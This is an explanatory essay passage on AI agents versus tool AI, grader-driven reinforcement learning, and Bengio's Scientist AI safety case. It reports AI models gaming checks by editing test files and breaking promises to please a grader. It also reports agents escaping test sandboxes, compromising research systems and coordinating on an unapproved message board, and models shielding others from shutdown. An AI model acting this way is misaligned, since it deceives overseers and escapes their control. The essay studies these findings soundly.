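*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) sorted AI agents into five levels by how much the model controls. All four authors worked at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

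| Level | What the model controls | What people still control |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | Everything |
| Router | Which prepared path the program takes | What each path does |
| Tool call | How the program uses a function, including the inputs | Which functions the program carries out |
| Multi-step agent | Which functions to use, when, how and whether to continue | Which functions exist |
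| Fully autonomous agent | The writing and running of new code | Nothing |

Only a few lines of code separate the first level from the fourth. A company that sells access to a pure predictor can't ensure the predictor stays a tool, because any customer can write the loop. But early agents such as AutoGPT mostly failed at long tasks. Their models had learned to continue text but hadn't been trained to finish a job.

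### Reinforcement learning and the grader

Developers then used reinforcement learning to train models for such jobs. They give a model a programming problem, let it reason in writing and run commands, and have an automatic grader score the result, for example by running tests on the finished program. This training rewards the model for what its outputs bring about, rather than for matching existing text as pretraining does. That makes the model more goal-directed, so the simulator view fits it less well.

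A model can get a high score by doing something its developers did not intend. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained two models on coding problems and accepted any program that passed the tests. Both models learned to change the test files.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, studied whether models learn to put their grader's preferences above other people's. This is hard to measure because a model that tries to please the grader and one that does what its developers intend behave alike whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. The researchers therefore changed what the models believed. They generated thousands of false memos, articles and papers in which the grader preferred one thing and somebody else preferred the opposite. They trained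 one copy of a model on these documents and another on documents with the preferences swapped, then gave both copies the same tasks. If each copy does what it believes the grader prefers, the model is putting the grader's preferences first.

The researchers first used conflicts over harmless matters of style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. They tested four stages of one training run of OpenAI's o3 model, without its safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model became more likely during training to follow the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. Its choices changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader.

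Another experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could finish its task only by breaking the promise. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who wanted honesty. The other described a grader that rewarded honesty and leaders who wanted the task finished.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
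|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version had broken its promise about as often before it saw any of the documents, so the documents did not teach it to lie. The belief that the grader rewarded honesty made it keep its promise.

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model's honesty depend on what it expects a grader to reward, but the evidence comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The rise was smaller or uncertain on two of the four main sets of style tests. The extra training on false documents may have changed more than the intended beliefs. The figures don't describe the version of o3 that the public used, which had received safety training. The experiment also doesn't show whether a model seeks the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

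Tool AI therefore needs more than a limit on actions. A company could use the same training on a system that only answers questions, rewarding the answers that a grader likes. People would still take every action, but the system might learn to word its answers to get high ratings.

### Agents as products

Companies have strong commercial reasons to build agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that users want agents and investors are excited about them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year.

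Early in 2025, Mitchell and colleagues wrote that technology companies had held back from releasing agents that make purchases on their own, because an agent connected to a bank account could empty it. Less than two years later, Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) that OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and buy things through accounts the user connects. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts with Meta's agent, Muse, in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026).

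Agents have also become much better at paid work. The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2.

At that rate, about 59 projects in 100 still fall short, so a client who can't tell which ones has to check them all. Similarly, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Gwern was right that companies would turn tools into agents, but the human bottleneck has lasted even at a company with strong reasons to remove it. The 88% figure isn't evidence that tools can compete with agents, though,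 because someone who steers a coding agent is still supervising an agent.

### Agents that left their test environments

According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, agents broke out of their isolated environments in 2026 during the company's internal tests of hacking ability, for which it had reduced the models' safeguards. The agents compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems and some of Hugging Face's, though nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two of the evaluation group's staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, found that the agents had coordinated over several days on a message board that nobody had approved.

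Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that OpenAI improved its test security, but agents escaped again in September and the company paused training again. Tests of hacking ability with reduced safeguards provide little evidence of how often agents would escape in ordinary use. But they show that limits on an agent's surroundings can fail at a leading company, even after it has tried to repair them. A tool in Karnofsky's sense could have described such an attack, but a person would have had to carry it out.

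### The case for restraint

Mitchell and colleagues argued that the more control people give up to an AI agent, the greater the risks to them. An error in a single answer may be easy to catch, but in a long series of actions one mistake can lead to more. An agent that can write and run any code can also do things its developers never thought to block. They found no clear benefit in full autonomy that would justify these risks. They preferred agents that leave people some control, and did not call for building only tools.

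Their historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when computers wrongly reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared the warning systems and found the error. The example supports human control over rare, grave decisions, where people have other evidence to check. It supports human review of every step in routine work less.

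The paper does not address what happens if rivals build fully autonomous agents anyway. A company that followed its advice could lose customers to one that ignored it. The five levels could help lawmakers write a rule that binds both companies, because an inspector can check whether a program lets a model run code it has written. But coding agents now routinely run their own code, so the rule would have to depend on how well developers confine that code. The escapes at OpenAI show that confining it is hard.

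Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, has proposed legal limits on its development. In *Close the Gates* (2023), he called for hard national and international limits to keep anyone from building AI that surpasses people at cognitive tasks in general. In *Keep The Future Human* (2025), he argued that the danger comes from combining autonomy, generality and intelligence. Systems without the full combination include self-driving cars, which are autonomous but narrow, and pure language models, which are general but do not act on their own. Aguirre would ban systems strong in all three until developers can guarantee they are secure.

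He uses "tool AI" for any AI that people can control, not only systems that leave every action to a person. Max Tegmark, another co-founder of the institute, uses the term similarly. In a 2025 CNBC interview, he counted even a self-driving car as a tool if its makers can give very reliable guarantees that people will stay in control.

Aguirre's measures include official tracking of the computing power AI uses, hard caps on it, and strict liability for developers of systems that combine the three properties. Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm its system causes even if nobody proves carelessness. That liability could make a tool more profitable than a riskier agent.

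Liability therefore applies directly to rivals under the same law, but courts may not be able to reach a developer abroad. The caps on computing power are meant for that case. Training the largest models takes huge numbers of advanced chips, which few companies can make, so governments have a chance of finding a secret project. Aguirre would enforce the caps through the hardware as well as the law. A country that makes its own chips could still refuse to comply, and better algorithms will let developers do more under any fixed cap. A cap also restricts a large predictor as much as a large agent, and it can't stop someone from adding scaffolding to an existing model.

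*Keep The Future Human* also argues that giving up such systems would strengthen national security. Aguirre expects superintelligent agents to take power away from whoever builds them, so a country would gain nothing by building them first. A government that believed this would have little reason to cheat, but governments would have strong reason to cheat if they expected to keep control or wanted only somewhat better agents for their armies or companies. The proposal therefore depends on persuading governments of the danger as well as inspecting their chips.

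In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released a public statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be developed safely and controllably. This is narrower than a ban on agents, because agents below that level could stay on the market. The narrower demand is easier for companies to accept, but someone would have to decide when a system was approaching the limit, and a rival could keep improving its agents until then.

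Some of the pressure for common limits now comes from developers. OpenAI has called for joint action by the leading laboratories, and for government measures that change their incentives and help them monitor one another. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. This weakens the claim that competitors would never agree to any restraint. But the proposed limits concern capability, and OpenAI still sells systems that act. Two days after publishing the proposal, it opened Dots to subscribers who pay $20 a month.

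## Bengio's Scientist AI, 2025 to 2026

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, wants to change how developers train AI. His design, Scientist AI, is a predictor that explains data and estimates probabilities but has no goals of its own. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to build it. In an April 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he said LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropy and was negotiating with governments for much more.

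### Bengio's diagnosis

Bengio thinks that both stages of training give language models goals nobody chose. Pretraining can pass on the drive for self-preservation found in human writing, and reinforcement learning makes instrumental goals useful. In the September 2026 post *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio adds that "whatever human raters approve of" is a vague target, because a model can win approval by flattering raters or withholding information from them.

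The experiment on OpenAI's o3 supports the claim about reward. The evidence about imitation is less clear. In April, Bengio cited models that had protected other models from being shut down, which he found hard to explain by reward. By September he was also arguing that reward-seeking agents with overlapping goals have good reason to cooperate, so this behaviour could come from either imitation or reward training.

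### The 2025 design

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, proposed a system with two parts. A world model generates theories that explain the data, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. To avoid self-fulfilling predictions, the system could answer as if it did not exist, much like Armstrong's counterfactual oracle. They foresaw three uses:

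- helping scientists with research, for example in medicine;
- serving as a guardrail, which blocks an agent's proposed action when the predicted harm is too high;
- helping researchers build even more capable AI without relying on agents to do it.

The guardrail makes the proposal less vulnerable to competition than Karnofsky's, because it is useful even if companies go on building agents.

*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the design again for general readers. It treats agency as a combination of intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, meaning the actions open to a system. Scientist AI is supposed to have a lot of intelligence but little goal-directedness and few affordances. A generator proposes hypotheses and arguments, and an estimator assigns them probabilities. Only the estimator has to be neutral, since a misleading argument should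 do little damage if the estimator gives it a low probability.

### How the predictor would learn

In July 2026, LawZero released the full safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe under stated conditions, as *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). Its method starts with the same text that companies use to train language models. Software rewrites each claim as a record that somebody made it. For example, a website's claim that the Earth is flat becomes a record that the website made this claim on a certain date, which is true even though the claim is false. Only direct measurements, program outputs and proven statements appear as plain facts. Engineers would sort whole sources into these categories, so nobody would have to check every sentence. The paper sets out what the rewriting must achieve but gives no finished algorithm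 for it.

The predictor then has to explain the records. A component called the Explainer proposes possible reasons for each one. If the record is someone's claim, the reasons must include the possibility that the claim is true. The predictor therefore has to estimate how likely the claim is to be true, even in subjects such as politics, where the data contain few plain facts. Users can later ask whether the claim is true, rather than what a person would say about it.

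Suppose a company posts 100 testimonials for a drug and would have posted them whether or not the drug worked. The testimonials are no evidence either way, so if the probability that the drug works was 10% before, it stays at 10%. Now add measurements from a trial that gives a good result 80% of the time if the drug works and 5% of the time if it doesn't. After a good result, the probability is

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 64%.

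The numbers are invented, but the predictor should follow the same rule. The result is called a Bayesian posterior, which is the probability obtained by giving every theory an initial weight and then adjusting each weight by how well the theory explains the data. Bengio and colleagues would give simpler theories more initial weight. No computer can do this exactly for all the theories that language can express, so a neural network approximates it. The training penalty reaches zero only when the network's answers equal the posterior.

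Bengio and colleagues call such a predictor honest because its answers depend on the data and the initial weights, not on what the answers will cause. It can still be wrong. They also assume that the predictor will usually favor real facts as explanations, because one fact can account for many different texts. For example, a bridge collapse can explain news reports, photographs and insurance claims. The assumption is plausible for bridges but less certain for people's motives, which nobody observes directly. Bengio expects the predictor to give middling probabilities where it has learned too little, but only experiments can show whether it would.

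The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out to Bengio that ordinary language models already reject the claim that the Earth is flat most of the time. Bengio agreed, and said the problem was greater with prejudices that most writers share.

### Taking away the reward for influence

Consequence invariance requires that training never favour a predictor for what its answers cause in the world. Developers may train the predictor to forecast the effects of its own answers, but they may not reward it for those effects. They must also choose between versions by how well each explains a fixed set of past data. This requirement removes the incentive that favoured bank runs in the earlier example. Events after release can enter the data for a later training run, but only as more facts to explain. A company would break the rule if it chose its next predictor by how much customers liked the effects of the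 last one.

The formal version relies on symmetry. For example, a counter might move left or right at random along a number line, with an announcement of "right" making a move to the right more likely. A predictor could steer the counter to +10 by announcing "right" whenever the counter is below 10 and "left" whenever it is above. Swapping left and right produces a predictor that steers the counter to −10. If the +10 and −10 outcomes were equally likely to begin with, training cannot favor one predictor over the other.

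A fully trained predictor that respects the symmetry can't favour +10 over −10. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that it could still steer towards 0, which is its own mirror image. They also say that outsiders would find it difficult to test for the property from a system's answers alone.

The predictor must still handle forecasts that affect the events they predict. For each probability *q* that the system might announce, the predictor estimates how likely the event would be after that announcement. The scaffolding then looks for a *q* that equals the predictor's estimate. In the bank example, 5% and 99% both qualify. The scaffolding chooses between them using a written rule that people can inspect, such as taking the forecast that leads to less harm, and announces 5%.

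Unlike the counterfactual oracle, this method gives forecasts that should remain accurate after people read them. But researchers can observe only what happens after the forecast that was announced. Fornasiere and colleagues call it an open problem to predict accurately what would have happened after a different forecast. The safety case suggests staging small situations in which forecasts affect outcomes and adding the results to the training data.

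### The guardrail and the bound

Before the system releases an answer, the scaffolding asks the predictor how likely a specified harm is if the answer goes out (*p*₁) and if it does not (*p*₀). It withholds the answer if the increase in log-odds,

ln[*p*₁/(1 − *p*₁)] − ln[*p*₀/(1 − *p*₀)],

reaches a limit set by people. If an answer raises the chance of harm from 0.1% to 1%, the increase is about 2.3, so a limit of 1 would block it. The method assumes that silence is the safe choice, which is not true of, say, an alarm in a hospital.

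The guardrail is the same predictor, used to estimate the danger of its own answers. To cause serious harm, the predictor would therefore have to underestimate that danger, usually many times. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if, even with its guardrail, all its uses together would raise the log-odds of the harm above a second limit.

They argue that such predictors are rare and that nothing in training favors them. Bengio (2025) compared this to Go in the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*. If only one move in 100 is good and a player needs 100 good moves, random play wins with probability 10⁻²⁰⁰. Go programs learn to win because their training rewards winning, whereas Scientist AI's training would not reward any outcome in the world.

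The main theorem states that, at every step of training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C*_bad × *R*_shell.

Before training, randomly initialised networks can be sorted into narrow bands of networks with about the same training penalty. *R*_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band. *C*_bad is an upper limit on the factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share within a band. The proof multiplies the two numbers and averages over the bands, so the theorem is reassuring only to the extent that both numbers are small.

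Suppose, for illustration, that harm requires ten errors and each error occurs in one predictor in 100. *R*_shell is then 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰, if the errors are independent, but 0.01 if a single shared flaw causes all ten.

| How the ten errors arise | *R*_shell | Bound if *C*_bad is 1 | Bound if *C*_bad is 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 10⁻²⁰ | 10⁻²⁰ | 10⁻¹⁸ |
| From one shared flaw | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 |

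The last bound is empty, since every probability is at most 1.

The safety case gives the example of a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Seriously harming 100 users might take 100 wrong judgements per user. If each error has a one in 100 chance and the errors are independent, the probability is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bengio and colleagues say that the figure is only illustrative and that their theorem does not assume independence. Still, a neural network uses much of the same machinery for similar questions. If it fails to recognise slow manipulation in one conversation, it will probably fail in many others, so errors from a shared flaw seem more realistic than independent ones.

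Bengio suggested in the interview that not much evil could come from a randomly initialised network, but that is because such a network can't do anything well. The theorem needs dangerous predictors to be rare even among accurate ones. Random networks almost never reach that accuracy, so researchers can't measure this rarity by sampling them and counting. Bengio and colleagues accept that nobody can compute either number directly, and propose searching for dangerous predictors at each level of accuracy. Finding many would refute a claim that *R*_shell is small, but finding none would not prove it.

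The bound also leaves out several dangers:

- misuse by people who put honest answers to harmful ends;
- honest mistakes caused by too little data or computation;
- agents built on top of the predictor;
- hostile prompts, deliberately skewed training data, and interactions between several predictors.

Even a perfect posterior can miss a hazard if the data contain no sign of it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) states the main limits and calls the result a formal case that rests on assumptions, "not an absolute guarantee".

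### Objections and replies

A predictor might develop a goal even though nobody rewards it for having one. If it learns to plan, as Bostrom and Carlsmith warned, it could answer accurately throughout training and start steering people after release. Bengio and colleagues reply that the predictor keeps no memory between questions, that steering takes many coordinated errors, and that training penalises those errors. This reply works well for a predictor that starts steering during training, because its accuracy suffers, but less well for one that errs only in situations training never covered. There, the argument depends on such cases being rare, and therefore on the two unmeasured numbers.

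The predictor might also contain knowledge that doesn't appear in its answers. Researchers call the problem of extracting it "eliciting latent knowledge". The separate wording for facts helps, and so does requiring explanations in ordinary language, which people can check. Bengio claims this solves only part of the problem. With enough data and computation, he says, the predictor's answers may still omit some of its knowledge but will not confidently assert a falsehood. That may be enough for a guardrail, which can block an action when the predictor is uncertain. But he also warned that the method could fail if the Explainer's words drift from their normal meanings, because a statement such as "this action is safe" would then no longer mean what readers think it does.

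Some critics doubt that a system can learn cause and effect without acting, since correlations alone don't show what causes what. This resembles Gwern's argument that agents learn better. Bengio answers that the predictor can learn from records of other people's experiments and other agents' actions. It can also estimate which new experiment would be most informative, and people or separate software can then run it. This answers the objection in principle, though learning this way is somewhat slower.

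Cost is a bigger obstacle. Wiblin estimated that using Scientist AI to monitor an equally capable model would roughly double the computing bill, because a company would have to train both. Bengio agreed, but thought a specialised guardrail could be smaller. The mathematical argument applies only to a predictor trained from scratch, and training one at full scale would cost billions of dollars. LawZero therefore plans to train small models from scratch and fine-tune larger existing ones, then check whether the models become more honest without losing ability.

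Bengio admits that Scientist AI may also arrive too late, and that companies absorbed in competition may not pay attention. He proposes releasing a fine-tuned guardrail first, to gain time for the full version. The guardrail could be ready soon, but it would lack the full version's guarantee.

The safety case contains no experiments and lists tests of its assumptions as future work. In late November 2026, LawZero's *Research* page listed no trained Scientist AI, but it also omitted the safety case, so it may have been out of date. The one experiment described on the page tested whether ordinary language models detect changes to their own internal activity.

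### From predictor to agent

In the April interview, Bengio said he had overemphasized non-agentic AI in his earlier talks, because "what the world is demanding and building are these agents". After the guardrail, he wants to build an agent from the predictor. A program would use the predictor to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve the user's goal while also meeting a safety goal, and use these probabilities to choose an action.

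This is close to Karnofsky's 2011 loop, except that the last step carries out the best action instead of reporting it. Tallinn had worried about that change. Bengio adds a separate check for harm and states goals in ordinary language instead of as a utility function. But the result is an agent, and by building it he accepts much of Gwern's economic argument.

The reasons for trusting the predictor's training still apply after the change, because a fixed predictor does not acquire goals when a program queries it repeatedly. But the bound no longer holds, because it assumes that causing harm requires a pattern of errors that training is unlikely to produce. A search for good actions can exploit errors that have no pattern. Suppose the guardrail wrongly passes one harmful action in 1,000. It will almost certainly block a single harmful proposal, but a program that considers 10,000 harmful actions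 will find about ten that pass, and it may carry out whichever best serves the user's goal.

Bengio recognises this problem and compares it to jailbreaks, the prompts people use to get around a chatbot's restrictions. He would train a single network both to choose actions and to judge harm, and keep it from optimising where its judgements of harm are uncertain. He told 80,000 Hours that the same kind of mathematics gives such an agent similar guarantees. The safety case published three months later does not include that proof. It leaves agents to future work and warns that training the predictor on the results of its own actions would bring back the incentive the design is meant to remove.

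An owner could also remove the guardrail, or tell the system to preserve itself. Bengio's political remedy is for a group of countries to agree to develop advanced AI safely, share its benefits and not use it to dominate others, with inspections that work even between governments that distrust each other. He thinks governments would find it easier to impose strict rules once somebody had shown that a safe system can also be competitive.

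Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio, proposed an agent in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). It uses a world model to predict the results of possible actions and picks those that best meet its objectives. LeCun argues that objectives designers build in permanently can serve as guardrails. He calls the approach objective-driven AI. He left Meta in late 2025 to start Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, which works on world models.

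LeCun's system and Bengio's planned agent both use predictions to search for actions, so both can fail when those predictions are wrong. The main difference is that LeCun relies on designers to write objectives that rule out harm even when a capable planner looks for ways around them, while Bengio relies on an honest estimate of harm, with the harm described in ordinary language and ambiguity treated as a reason to refuse.
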